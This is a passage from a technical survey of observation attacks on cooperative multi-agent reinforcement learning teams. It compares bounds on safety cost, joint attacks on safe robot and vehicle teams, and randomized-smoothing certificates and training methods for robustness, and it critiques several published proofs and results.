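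The 2020 and 2022 attacks used perturbations of different sizes, so the table doesn't show that the 2020 attack is stronger, even though it left a QMIX team on the same map with fewer points. Which perturbations were larger depends on how they are measured. If the agents in both studies had 96 features, the later study's L∞ budget of 0.05 would allow an L2 norm of at most 0.49 per agent. The average in Lin and colleagues' 2020 attack was at least 0.85, so the attacked Stalker faced larger perturbations than any agent in the later study. But if Guo, Chen and colleagues attacked all five agents in 2022, their joint perturbation could have an L2 norm of 1.1, which may be more than the single Stalker's.

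Each study also trained its own teams, and the results of Li and colleagues show how much robustness can vary with the training settings. A fair ranking would require every attack to target the same agents in the same trained teams, with the same budget in the same norm. The comparisons within Andam and colleagues' study come closest, because the attackers faced the same teams at the same L∞ budgets. The ranking of those attackers could still change under an L2 budget, because their perturbations differ in L2 length. One kind of random noise adds or subtracts the full ε in every feature, which gives the greatest L2 length that an L∞ budget allows. The perpendicular perturbations are shorter because they can leave almost half of the features unchanged.

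## Bounds on safety cost when some agents are attacked

An attack can make a StarCraft team lose points and battles, but it can also make robots or vehicles collide, and a high score on the task doesn't make up for collisions. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning therefore measure danger separately, as a *cost*, and train agents to maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. An observation attack can push the cost over this limit without lowering the reward. Zhu and colleagues prove bounds on the added cost when an attacker alters the observations of m agents in a team of n. The bounds hold for any norm, including L2, but all the experiments use L∞.

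### Rewards, costs and limits

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, describe a safe team as playing a *constrained Markov game*. All agents share one reward, but each agent also has its own costs, whose expected discounted total must stay below a limit. Zhu and colleagues study the sum of the agents' costs.

Let V_c(s) be the team's expected discounted cost from state s without an attack. Let Q_c(s, a) be that cost if the team first takes the joint action a and then follows its policy. The *excess cost*, which is the cost under attack minus the cost without one, is the counterpart of the value gap, and the earlier bounds apply to it with costs in place of rewards. The safety bounds also include the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

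### The bound for one agent

The bound for teams extends a single-agent result by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. It uses four quantities besides the discount factor γ:

- ε is the perturbation budget, in any one norm.
- L is the policy's Lipschitz constant in the same norm, so a perturbation of size ε changes the action distribution by a total variation distance of at most Lε.
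- C is the largest cost of a single step.
- p is the largest probability, over all actions, that the next state is unsafe, meaning that entering it has a cost.

If the attacker alters only the current observation, then

excess cost ≤ 2LεC(p + γ/(1−γ))

The proof multiplies the largest total change in action probabilities that the false observation can cause, 2Lε, by the largest expected cost any action can have, C(p + γ/(1−γ)). The second limit holds because the next step costs at most C with probability p, and all later steps together cost at most γC/(1−γ). The factor of 2 can be removed because the false observation moves at most Lε of probability from some actions to others and costs are never negative, so the average cost rises by at most Lε times the largest Q_c.

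Liu and colleagues conclude from the term p that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but the bound gives it little support, because p is at most 1 and the bracket is p + 99 when γ = 0.99. The 99 covers the case where an agent incurs the full cost at every later step after one wrong action, even though the attack has stopped and the agent is following its normal policy again.

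Accounting for recovery gives a much lower bound. If the unattacked policy's expected cost from any state is at most W, γW can replace γC/(1−γ). With C = 1 and W = 0.5, the bracket shrinks to p + 0.495, and the distance from danger now matters. But W must hold for every state that a wrong action can lead to, while the limit on cost applies only to the average over starting states.

Liu and colleagues attacked a simulated car that is rewarded for speed and incurs a cost for crossing a boundary or driving too fast. Within an L∞ budget of 0.05, they searched for false observations that trigger actions with a high predicted cost. This attack raised the average cost per episode from 0.16 to 184. Another attack, which changed the car's actions as much as possible whenever the car was in a risky state, raised it only to 3.7.

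The attack that raised the safety cost also increased the reward, from 561 to 625, because the car drove faster. An attack can raise both whenever the limit on cost forces a policy to give up reward. Any policy that earns more than the best permitted one must break the limit. Liu and colleagues also prove that when such a policy exists, the best permitted policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit, so any attack that raises that cost breaks the limit. The proof assumes the agent can choose at random between policies at the start of an episode.

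### From one agent to m agents

For a team, L is the largest of the agents' Lipschitz constants, and each attacked agent has its own budget ε. Let B be the most that one agent can change Q_c by switching its action while the others keep theirs. Zhu and colleagues assume that B is at most c(p + γ/(1−γ)), where the constant c measures one agent's influence on the cost. If the team's cost per step never exceeds C, the assumption holds with c = C.

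Their Theorem 1 covers an attack on the current observations only:

excess cost ≤ 2m²εLc(p + γ/(1−γ))

The proof has three steps:

1. Each attacked agent's action distribution moves by at most Lε. The agents choose independently, so the joint distribution moves by at most mLε.
2. Switching the attacked agents' actions one after another changes Q_c by at most B each time, and so by at most mB in total.
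3. The excess cost is at most twice the product of these two limits, 2 · mLε · mB.

Theorem 2 covers an attack that continues throughout the episode. If the team's expected cost without an attack is at most κ, then

cost under attack ≤ κ + 2m²εLc · [1/(1−γ) + 2γmεL/(1−γ)²] · (p + γ/(1−γ))

where p is now the largest value over all states. The second term in the square brackets, multiplied by the factor in front, grows with m³ε². It comes from the inequality by Achiam and colleagues behind the 2020 bound, and corrects for the different states that the attacked team reaches.

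This correction is unnecessary because the identity behind the weighted bound for a team already averages over those states. Theorem 1 holds in every state, so the excess cost of a whole episode is at most the one-step bound divided by 1−γ. Zhu and colleagues use the same reasoning in their appendix for an attack that stops after K steps. As K goes to infinity, their formula covers a permanent attack and has no m³ε² term, so it is tighter than Theorem 2.

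### Testing the factor of m²

The factor of m² is also avoidable. Replacing one agent's action distribution at a time, as in the weighted bound for a team, changes the average of Q_c by at most LεB per agent. This needs only the assumptions that Zhu and colleagues already make. The one-step excess cost is therefore at most

mLεB ≤ mεLc(p + γ/(1−γ))

which is smaller than Theorem 1 by a factor of 2m.

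The published proof counts the agents twice. Its first factor bounds the probability that *at least one* attacked agent acts differently, and its second bounds the damage if *all* of them do. When Lε is small, usually only one agent acts differently at a time. On average, at most mLε agents do, and each adds at most B to the cost.

Suppose three agents of a team are under attack, each with an L2 budget of 0.1, and their policies have a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 in the L2 norm. Each agent's distance Lε is then at most 0.01. Let γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, and let the team's safety cost be at most 1 per step, so c = 1. The factor p + γ/(1−γ) is 9.1, and Theorem 1 gives a bound of 2 · 9 · 0.01 · 9.1 = 1.64. For the whole episode, Theorem 2 multiplies this by 10 + 5.4 to give 25.2, which is more than the largest possible total discounted cost, 10. The one-at-a-time bound is 0.27 for one step and 2.7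 for the episode.

The table compares bounds on the excess cost of a whole episode for different numbers of attacked agents. The last column gives the coupling bound from the single-agent section, adapted to costs between 0 and 1.

| Attacked agents (L2, ε = 0.1 each) | Theorem 2 | Appendix bound, permanent attack | One agent at a time | Coupling bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
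| 2 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 25 | 16 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 136 | 66 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Largest possible | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With γ = 0.99 and three attacked agents, the bound in Theorem 2 is below the largest possible cost only if each agent's distance is less than about 0.0004. For the one-at-a-time bound, each distance only has to be less than about 0.0034.

No general bound in terms of B can grow more slowly than linearly. Suppose each agent has a wrong action that immediately adds 1 to the team's cost and has no later effect. The agents choose it with probability Lε on false observations and never on true ones. Then B is 1, and the excess cost is exactly mLε per step.

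Zhu and colleagues' appendix also contains two "lower bounds", but neither shows that an attack can make the cost grow with m². The one-step version is the upper bound with a minus sign, so it limits how far an attack could *reduce* the cost. The episode version is only the statement that the total cost can't be negative.

Actual damage can still grow faster than linearly over some range. Suppose two vehicles collide only if both make a mistake, and each of m attacked vehicles makes one with probability Lε. The expected number of collisions per step is then m(m−1)/2 · (Lε)², which grows quadratically in both m and ε. This total stays within the linear bound because B must count every vehicle that one vehicle could hit. One of Zhu and colleagues' test environments, a road intersection, uses a similar cost that sums the danger over all pairs of nearby vehicles.

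Zhu and colleagues infer from the m² term that attacking more agents may raise the cost more than enlarging the perturbations would. The linear bound doesn't support this, because m and ε enter it only as a product, so doubling either one doubles the bound.

If the attacker has one joint L2 budget for the whole team, the bound grows only as √m, like the earlier sum of distances. Doubling the budget then raises the bound more than doubling the number of attacked agents does.

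### Choosing actions jointly

The attack by Zhu and colleagues requires access to the agents' policies and to the critics used to train them. Like Lin and colleagues' attack on the Stalker, it first chooses harmful actions and then looks for false observations that trigger them.

In the first stage, the attacker searches for the combination of actions by the attacked agents that leads to the highest predicted cost, even after the other agents have corrected for it:

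maximize over a_M, minimize over v: Q_c(s, a_M, a_U + v)

Here a_M denotes the attacked agents' actions, a_U the other agents' normal actions, and v the other agents' corrections. The search limits each correction in proportion to the usual spread of that agent's actions. In the second stage, a gradient search adjusts the false observations within the budget to bring the attacked agents' actions as close as possible to the chosen ones.

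Corrections are included because when a team is at its cost limit and some agents push the cost up, the others must push it down by the same amount to stay within the limit. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a correction exists for small changes, provided that the other agents can affect the cost at all.

However, the policies are fixed and all agents act at the same time, so the unattacked agents take their normal actions in the current step. They can respond only from the next step, once the state has changed, and their policies are not guaranteed to produce the correction in the proof. The minimum over v is therefore a guess about their later behaviour.

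The guess seems useful. At the intersection, with one attacked vehicle and an L∞ budget of 0.04, the attack did the most damage when it allowed for moderate corrections. The attack also predicted the direction in which the other vehicles changed their next actions better than a version without the guess did.

As in StarCraft, the first stage may choose an action that no permitted false observation can trigger. The second stage then picks the nearest action that one can trigger, which may be much less harmful than another triggerable action.

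Zhu and colleagues also want the attack to go unnoticed, so they look for a higher cost without a loss of reward.

### Six agents and two robot hands

In the hand-manipulation task, six agents control two simulated robot hands that turn two objects around each other. Each step in which a certain finger is outside its permitted range adds 1 to the team's safety cost, so the totals below are undiscounted counts of unsafe steps per episode.

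Zhu and colleagues tested four training algorithms, two of which, MACPO and MAPPO-Lag, come from Gu and colleagues. MACPO restricts each policy update to keep the predicted cost below the limit, and MAPPO-Lag adds a penalty for cost to MAPPO. The other two, HASAC-Lag and WCMASAC, are multi-agent variants of soft actor-critic. HASAC-Lag penalizes the average cost, and WCMASAC penalizes the high end of the range of possible costs.

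The table gives the mean cost when three of the six agents are attacked, each with an L∞ budget of 0.06. The "cost-guided" attack changes the observations along the gradient of the predicted cost, without choosing target actions first. The joint attack is the version that maximizes predicted cost.

| Algorithm (L∞, ε = 0.06, 3 agents attacked) | Cost, no attack | Cost, random noise | Cost, cost-guided attack | Cost, joint attack | Reward, no attack | Reward, joint attack |
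|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 21.4 | 619 | 627 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 26.3 | 633 | 635 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 42.2 | 46.8 | 543 | 552 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 122.6 | 129.8 | 526 | 538 |

The MAPPO-Lag result is the clearest evidence that a worst-case attack matters. This team had no unsafe steps without an attack or under random noise, but it had 21.4 per episode under the joint attack.

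For MACPO, random noise did almost as much damage as the joint attack. The difference is 1.0, while the standard deviations are 45.9 and 41.5, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack is worse than noise. It doesn't show this for HASAC-Lag either, where noise caused a slightly higher cost than the attack. Zhu and colleagues ran statistical tests comparing their attack with other critic-guided attacks, but not with noise. For MAPPO-Lag, the joint attack caused 2.8 more unsafe steps than the cost-guided attack, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 5.57.

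These comparisons also don't isolate the benefit of choosing actions jointly, because the cost-guided attack already evaluates the attacked agents' actions together. The two attacks differ mainly in the corrections and the separate search for target actions.

The agents trained with MACPO were unsafe in many steps even without an attack. Gu and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the algorithm keeps the safety cost within its limit after every update, but *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that in practice, sampling errors and approximations remove this guarantee for individual episodes.

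The proof has a gap because it doesn't fully account for the agents' effects on one another's costs. It bounds the rise in an agent's cost using only the effect of that agent's own actions on the cost and a term for policy changes weighted by the same effect. Suppose agent 2 decides whether the team enters a state where agent 1 incurs a cost, and agent 1's own actions make no difference. The bound on the rise in agent 1's cost is then zero, even if agent 2 starts entering that state more often.

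The joint attack didn't lower the mean reward for any of the four algorithms, whether one, two or three agents were attacked. The increases in mean reward are small compared with the standard deviations, so they don't show that the attack improved performance. A monitor that tracked only the reward would not have detected the extra unsafe steps.

Total cost alone can also be misleading. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) notes that total cost is the violation rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. An attack that ends episodes early can therefore lower the total while making each step more dangerous. Besides the total, that paper reports the violation rate per step and the share of episodes that ended early, whereas Zhu and colleagues report only totals.

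### Measured growth with m and ε

In the hand task, the excess cost grew more slowly than the square of the number of attacked agents. For WCMASAC, the joint attack added 6.0 unsafe steps with one attacked agent, 11.6 with two and 19.1 with three, which is close to linear. Quadratic growth from 6.0 would have given 24 with two and 54 with three. For MACPO, the attack added 40.4, 60.3 and 63.7 unsafe steps, so attacking the third agent made little difference. Growth this slow doesn't contradict a quadratic upper bound, but it is no reason to prefer that bound.

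Larger perturbations didn't always do more harm. In the hand task, WCMASAC's cost peaked at an L∞ budget of about 0.06 with two or three attacked agents. With one attacked agent, the attack was strongest between 0.04 and 0.06. On a simulated running robot, MACPO's cost only fluctuated once the budget exceeded 0.04, and the number of attacked agents had a more visible effect than the budget.

These tests may understate the effect of ε. Worst-case damage can't fall as the budget grows, so the measured peaks mean that the search failed to find the worst attacks at larger budgets. This last result may therefore give less support than it seems to for the claim that adding agents matters more than increasing ε.

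## Guaranteed reward under an L2 budget

A search that misses the worst attack makes a team look safer than it is. The bounds that avoid this problem need a Lipschitz constant, which is hard to compute for a large network and infinite for a policy that switches abruptly between actions. Randomized smoothing solves this by changing the policy so that the agent adds random noise to its own observation before it acts. The amount of noise then limits how much any L2 perturbation can change the agent's behaviour.

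### Noise on the observation

The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every feature. If the attacker shifts the observation by an L2 length of ε, the noisy observation still has a Gaussian distribution, but with its centre moved by ε. When ε is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap almost completely, so any policy that acts on the noisy observation must behave nearly the same way in both cases. If it chooses an action with probability p on the true observation, then under attack it chooses that action with probability at least

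Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The probability is also at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ). Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, state this comparison for any event that depends on the noisy observation.

The formula describes the worst case, in which the policy chooses the action exactly when the noisy observation falls on one side of a plane perpendicular to the perturbation. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about hypothesis tests, implies that no other rule with the same p loses more.

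The corridor is such a case. Robot 1 stands at 4.8 metres, goes left if its reading is below 5, and now adds noise with σ = 0.5 to the reading. It goes left with probability Φ(0.4) = 0.66. If the attacker adds half a metre to the reading, the probability falls to Φ(−0.6) = 0.27, as the formula predicts. When both robots add this noise, the optimal adversary on robot 1 lowers the team's value from 5.0 to 3.3. Without noise, it lowers the value from 10 to 0. Smoothing therefore raises the team's value under attack but halves it when there is no attack.

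The total variation distance between the two Gaussians is about 0.40 ε/σ for small ε, so the smoothed policy has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.40/σ in the L2 norm for any underlying network. The guarantee is for L2 because the noise is equally strong in all directions. For an L∞ budget of ε on d features, ε√d replaces ε in the formula.

### One budget for the whole episode

The new Lipschitz constant could go straight into the earlier bounds based on total variation distance, but Kumar and colleagues obtained a much better result by considering the episode as a whole. Suppose the smoothed policy reaches a certain total reward with probability p when there is no attack. Under any attack within their episode-wide L2 budget B, it reaches that reward with probability at least

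Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

For p = 0.9 and B/σ = 0.5, the bound is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − 0.5) ≈ Φ(0.78) ≈ 0.78, so the agent still reaches the reward in at least 78 percent of episodes. The actions at individual steps may change, as long as the final result doesn't change too often.

| Probability without attack | B/σ = 0.5 | B/σ = 1 | B/σ = 2 | B/σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

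Suppose the attacker can shift each of 100 observations by 0.05σ. The total L2 length is then 0.5σ, and under the episode guarantee a win rate of 90 percent can't fall below 78 percent. The step-by-step coupling bound allows a drop of 87 percentage points because it adds up the chance of a changed action at every step. The episode guarantee adds up the squares of the perturbations instead, so the loss it allows, while small, grows with √T rather than T.

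Applying the formula to every threshold gives a lower bound on average reward. If the total reward is non-negative, its average is the area under the curve that gives the probability of reaching each threshold. The formula lowers every point of that curve, and the area under the lowered curve is the guaranteed average. If the total reward is roughly normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation S, the guaranteed average is m − S·B/σ.

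### An attacker who watches the agent

The comparison between two Gaussians doesn't apply directly to an episode, because the attacker can react to earlier steps. The agent's first action reveals something about the noise it added to its first observation. If the attacker perturbs the second observation only when that noise was positive, half of the joint distribution of the two noisy observations shifts and the other half doesn't, so the result is no longer a single shifted Gaussian.

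Kumar and colleagues' proof handles this in three steps:

1. If the attacker makes random choices, some fixed set of choices does at least as much damage. The proof can therefore assume that the attacker follows a deterministic rule.
2. An attacker with budget left over can spend it at the last step. This can only lower the worst-case bound.
3. Given everything that happened before the last two perturbations, the remaining noise is still Gaussian and equally strong in all directions. The worst case therefore depends only on the combined length of these two perturbations, and a single perturbation of that length at the earlier step gives the same bound. Repeating this argument moves the entire budget to the first feature of the first observation.

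The resulting attacker doesn't react to anything, so the simple comparison applies to it with a shift of B. This attacker serves only to calculate a bound that also covers all the others, so it needn't be the strongest in any particular game.

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proves a similar result for defences that work in several steps. Later steps can depend on earlier noisy outputs without reducing the certified radius. The proof uses differential privacy, which measures how much a noisy output reveals about its input. Khilji and colleagues extend their comparison to episodes in which each shift depends on the history, provided the total squared length of the shifts stays within the limit in every possible run.

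### What "tight" means here

Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which an attack reaches the bound exactly. The agent earns the reward if the first feature of its noisy observation is below a threshold. No tighter bound can therefore be derived from p, B and σ alone, though in most games the true worst case will be milder.

Kumar and colleagues tested smoothed agents on four tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and the Atari games Freeway and Pong. In pole balancing and in a version of Pong that ends after one goal, the guaranteed reward of the smoothed agent was higher than the measured reward of an ordinary agent under attack. The attack had an L2 budget for the whole episode and used it at the steps where a wrong action would reduce the reward most. A similar attack on smoothed agents reduced the reward much less than the guarantee allows.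 The researchers couldn't tell whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak.

The guarantee was of little use for a full game of Pong, in which the first player to reach 21 goals wins. Kumar and colleagues point out that the theorem covers a worst case in which one perturbation affects all later rewards, whereas each round of Pong depends only slightly on the one before. This explanation may be incomplete, because if the rounds were independent, the standard deviation of the total reward over n rounds would grow only as √n, and the guaranteed loss per round for a fixed B/σ would shrink as 1/√n.

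Sampling is another likely cause. Kumar and colleagues estimated the reward probabilities from 10,000 episodes, and for full Pong they used an inequality that subtracts about 1.4 percentage points from each estimate. Even an agent that always reached the threshold would therefore get an estimate of only 98.6 percent. With B = 4σ, this limits the guaranteed probability to at most 4 percent for any agent.

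### The same theorem for a team

The proof does not depend on how the noisy observations lead to actions, so it also covers a team in which each agent adds its own noise. The observations of all the agents then form one long vector, and B limits the L2 norm of the combined perturbations over the whole episode. If the attacker instead has a separate L2 budget of ε for each of m agents at each of T steps, then B = ε√(mT). For four agents over 100 steps, B is 20ε, so keeping B/σ at or below 0.5 requires ε to be at most 0.025σ.

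Unlike the earlier bounds for teams, this one doesn't require the agents to choose actions independently given their observations. It can also limit how often safety failures occur. If a smoothed team collides in 1 percent of episodes without an attack, it collides in at most 3.4 percent under an attack with B/σ = 0.5.

### A certified radius for each agent

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022; conference version 2023) introduced the first certificates designed for cooperative teams. Its smoothed policy works differently from Kumar and colleagues' policy. At each step, the method draws 10,000 noisy versions of the team's observations and records the action each agent would take on each one. Each agent then takes the action it chose most often.

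Suppose an agent chooses its favourite action with probability at least p₁ under the noise, and any other action with probability at most p₂. Its favourite stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

d = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

At this distance, in the worst case, the probability of the most likely action has fallen and that of the second most likely has risen until the two are equal. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.128.

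In the corridor, robot 1 at 4.8 metres has a radius of 0.2 metres, exactly its distance from the 5-metre mark. But the vote recreates the original sharp rule, so a shift of half a metre still reduces the team's value to 0. A robot that acts on a single noisy reading instead still has some chance of turning the right way.

Counting votes for each agent separately works better than counting them for joint actions. Suppose four agents each have two actions and independently choose their favourites with probability 0.9. The favourite joint action has a probability of 0.66 and a radius of 0.93σ, compared with 1.28σ for each agent alone. The separate radii also cover more attacks, because they hold even if the attacker uses the full length on every agent at once. The radius for the whole team at each step is the smallest of the agents' radii.

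### Testing many agents at once

The probabilities are estimated from samples, so each certified radius may be wrong with a small probability α, which Mu and colleagues set to 0.01 for teams. Certifying four agents over 100 steps requires 400 tests. If each test had a 1 percent chance of error and the errors were independent, 98 percent of episodes would contain at least one error.

Mu and colleagues test whether each agent chooses its most frequent action at least half of the time. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the agents' p-values from smallest to largest and passes every agent up to the last rank k whose p-value is at most kα/N, where N is the number of agents. This limits the expected share of errors among the agents that pass. But a certificate for the team requires all the radii to be right, and the probability of at least one error can still be as high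 as Nα, the same limit as without any correction.

Before this step, the method multiplies each p-value by the agent's importance. An agent's importance is the predicted value of the team's joint action minus the average predicted value when that agent's action is drawn from its votes and the others' actions stay the same. Less important agents therefore pass more easily, on the grounds that their mistakes matter less to the team.

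The weighting has several problems:

- The product is no longer a valid p-value. An agent that chose its favourite action in 50.5 percent of 10,000 samples has a p-value of about 0.16 and should fail. With an importance of 0.05, the product is 0.008 and the agent passes.
- Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies every importance by ten, so the units of the reward can determine which agents pass.
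- Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the trained values don't reliably predict the team's reward when some agents act badly. The importance depends on exactly those predictions.
- Agents that fail don't count towards the team's radius, so that radius guarantees only the actions of the agents that passed.

A simpler correction would have been to divide α by the number of tests, which gives 0.000025 for 400 tests. For an agent that chose the same action in 90 percent of 10,000 samples, this reduces the certified radius by only about 2 percent.

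### Searching for the lowest team reward

Mu and colleagues use certified actions to bound the team's reward with a tree search, adapted from the single-agent method in *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021). Starting from the first state, the search follows each agent's top-ranked action, and also its second-ranked action if the agent fails its test. Each combination of these actions across agents leads to a new state, where the method samples and tests again. The certified reward is the lowest total reward along any path, and it holds for attacks up to the smallest radius found during the search.

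The tests used two small multi-agent games, Checkers with two agents and Switch with four. One set of teams used QMIX, which combines the agents' values in a mixing network, and the other used value decomposition networks (VDN), which add the values up. The radii are L2 lengths per agent and per step.

| Team | σ = 0.03: radius | σ = 0.03: reward | σ = 0.06: radius | σ = 0.06: reward | σ = 0.1: radius | σ = 0.1: reward |
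|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers | 0.0117 | 79.84 | 0.0221 | 79.84 | 0.0309 | 79.84 |
| QMIX, Checkers | 0.0144 | 19.96 | 0.0369 | 19.96 | 0.0384 | 19.96 |
| VDN, Switch | 0.0147 | 19.4 | 0.284 (see below) | 14.4 | 0.036 | 14 |
| QMIX, Switch | 0.0173 | −20 | 0.0233 | −20 | 0.038 | −20 |

The radius of 0.284 must be a misprint, probably for 0.0284. With 10,000 samples and α = 0.01, even an agent that chose the same action in every sample would get a radius of about 3.3σ, which is 0.2 for σ = 0.06.

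In ten of the twelve cases, a gradient attack reduced the reward to exactly the certified value. The exceptions were VDN on Switch with σ = 0.06 and σ = 0.1, where the team kept 19.4 and 14.4 points, respectively. More noise gave larger radii but also lowered the guaranteed reward on Switch. QMIX usually had larger radii than VDN but much lower rewards, and a guaranteed score of at least −20 is of little use when another team scores 19.4 on the same task.

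The search has a flaw that affects agents with three or more actions. When an agent fails its test, the published radius ensures only that its top two actions together keep at least half of the votes, so a third action can still win. Suppose an agent chooses two actions with probability 0.45 each and a third with probability 0.1. Apart from sampling error, its published radius is 1.28σ. But a shift of 0.9σ can raise the third action to 0.35 and lower the others to 0.32 each, and the search never explores that case. One of the top two is certain to win only if together they keep two thirds of the votes, which reduces the radius in this example to 0.85σ.

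The guarantee also assumes a deterministic environment, because the search follows only one next state for each joint action. It doesn't cover the delayed effects of a false observation on agents with recurrent networks, which QMIX usually uses. The published search compares each weighted p-value directly with α, without correcting for the number of tests, so the rewards in the table don't have an overall confidence level of 99 percent.

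### Per-step and episode budgets over 100 steps

Over 100 steps, a per-step L2 budget allows a total perturbation whose L2 norm is √100 = 10 times as large as under an episode budget of the same size. The table applies Kumar and colleagues' formula with σ = 0.1 to a team that, when not attacked, reaches its target reward in 90 percent of episodes.

| L2 budget of 0.01 for | Total length B | B/σ | Guaranteed probability |
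|---|---|---|---|
| the whole episode | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| each of 100 steps, one agent attacked | 0.1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| each of 100 steps, four agents attacked | 0.2 | 2 | 0.24 |

*CROP* gives the same formula for a budget of ε at each step, with ε√T in place of B, but its proof treats the perturbations as a fixed sequence. Kumar and colleagues' theorem extends the result to attackers who adapt.

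The tree search can cover much longer attacks if they are spread over many steps. Its radius of 0.0309 for VDN on Checkers applies to both agents at every step, so over 100 steps it would cover a total length of 0.44, or 4.4σ. At that length, the episode formula guarantees a success rate of at most 17 percent, even for a team that succeeded in all 10,000 sampled episodes. However, the episode formula covers an attacker who spends an entire episode budget of 0.1 on one observation, which is more than three times the tree search's radius. The tree search also certifies a policy that chooses actions by vote, whereas the episode formula certifies one that acts on a single noisy observation.

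### The price of a guarantee

Both guarantees apply only to the smoothed policy, so an operator who certifies a team with noise and then switches the noise off to improve performance loses them.

How much noise a policy can tolerate depends on the task. In *CROP*'s tests, Freeway agents tolerated a σ of up to 1.0, while a suitable σ for Pong was between 0.01 and 0.03. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) note in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that a smoothed agent's certified return is usually far below its return without noise, and that it falls quickly as the radius grows. They trained agents specifically for a larger certified radius, which doubled the certified return in some cases.

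Kumar and colleagues' method adds almost no computation in operation, because the agent draws one noise vector per step, but the certificate requires running many complete episodes beforehand. At the reported speeds, 10,000 episodes take about 1.3 hours for one-round Pong and 11 to 13 hours for the full game. With Mu and colleagues' method, the team must evaluate thousands of noisy observations before every action, both in the search and in operation.

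The search tree can also become unmanageably large. If each of four agents has two possible actions at a step, there are 16 combinations, and ten such steps produce about a trillion paths. Mu and colleagues abandon a path once its reward exceeds the lowest total found so far, but this works only if rewards can't be negative.

Discarding implausible noisy observations to reduce the damage from noise can invalidate the certificate. Khilji and colleagues give the example of a filter that discards nine out of ten noisy inputs. If 90 percent of the remaining votes go to one action, that action has only 9 percent of all the votes, and the standard formula requires the 9 percent figure. In another of their examples, using the wrong figure gives a radius of 0.19, but the decision changes at a distance of 0.1. Filtering is safe if the permitted observations form a convex set, such as a range of positions,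 but it may not be safe for a feature with discrete values, such as a StarCraft unit's type. Rounding every noisy observation to the nearest valid one does not invalidate the certificate.

### Recent certificates

Most of the newer methods are for single agents, although those that use an episode-wide L2 budget can apply to a team as Kumar and colleagues' theorem does. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average reward directly by convex optimization, without dividing the reward into thresholds. It also covers L1 budgets for observations and limits on the number of changed actions, and it reports higher guaranteed rewards than Kumar and colleagues' method under L2.

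That improvement would be impossible if the probabilities were known exactly. Kumar and colleagues' one-step game can be extended so that the reward falls gradually as the first feature rises, to match any given distribution of clean rewards. One perturbation then reaches the bound for every threshold at once, so no valid method that knows only this distribution can guarantee a higher average. Any valid gain must come from handling the samples better, for example by using more thresholds or losing less to sampling error.

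*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) certifies lower bounds on a measure that also penalizes variation in the total reward, which matters when an occasional disaster is worse than a slightly lower average. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, especially under large budgets, but too much caution lowered the bounds. For L2 budgets, Kumar and colleagues' guarantee already implies a bound on this measure because it holds for every reward threshold.

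Work on teams has moved in other directions. *Enhancing robustness of LLM-driven multi-agent systems through randomized smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to groups of language-model agents that must reach a consensus. Its guarantees cover the agents' decisions, not a team's total reward. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines smoothing with adversarial training, which the next section covers.

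## Training smoother policies to narrow the gap

Randomized smoothing lowers reward even without an attack, because the agent acts on noisy observations. Training can instead make the policy itself less sensitive to changes in its observations, so that it runs without added noise. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for teams with a method called ERNIE. The paper's theorems hold for any norm, and its traffic and particle-world experiments limit the training perturbations in L2. Its tests use random observation noise but no worst-case observation attacks.

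### When a smooth policy can be nearly optimal

A policy that ignores its observations is perfectly smooth but may be useless, so Bukharin and colleagues first ask when smoothness is compatible with high reward. They assume that the environment is smooth too. If two states are a distance d apart, the reward for any given action may differ by at most L_r·d, and the probabilities of the next states may differ by at most L_P·d in total. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. The optimal action values Q*(s, a) then change by at most L_Q per unit of distance, where

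L_Q = L_r + γL_P/(1−γ)

Their nearly optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a) · log|A| / τ), where |A| is the number of actions and τ is a tolerance that trades reward for smoothness. According to their Theorem 3.2, this policy loses at most 2τ/(1−γ) in value from any state, and its action probabilities change in total by at most |A| log|A| L_Q/τ per unit of distance between states.

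The printed proof has a small error. With this setting, its bound on the probability of a bad action is 1, not τ. The theorem is still true, because a standard entropy argument limits the loss to τ/(1−γ), half the published figure. The factor |A| in the smoothness bound is also unnecessary, which matters for teams, where |A| counts joint actions. For four agents with five actions each, |A| log|A| is about 4,000, while log|A| is 6.4.

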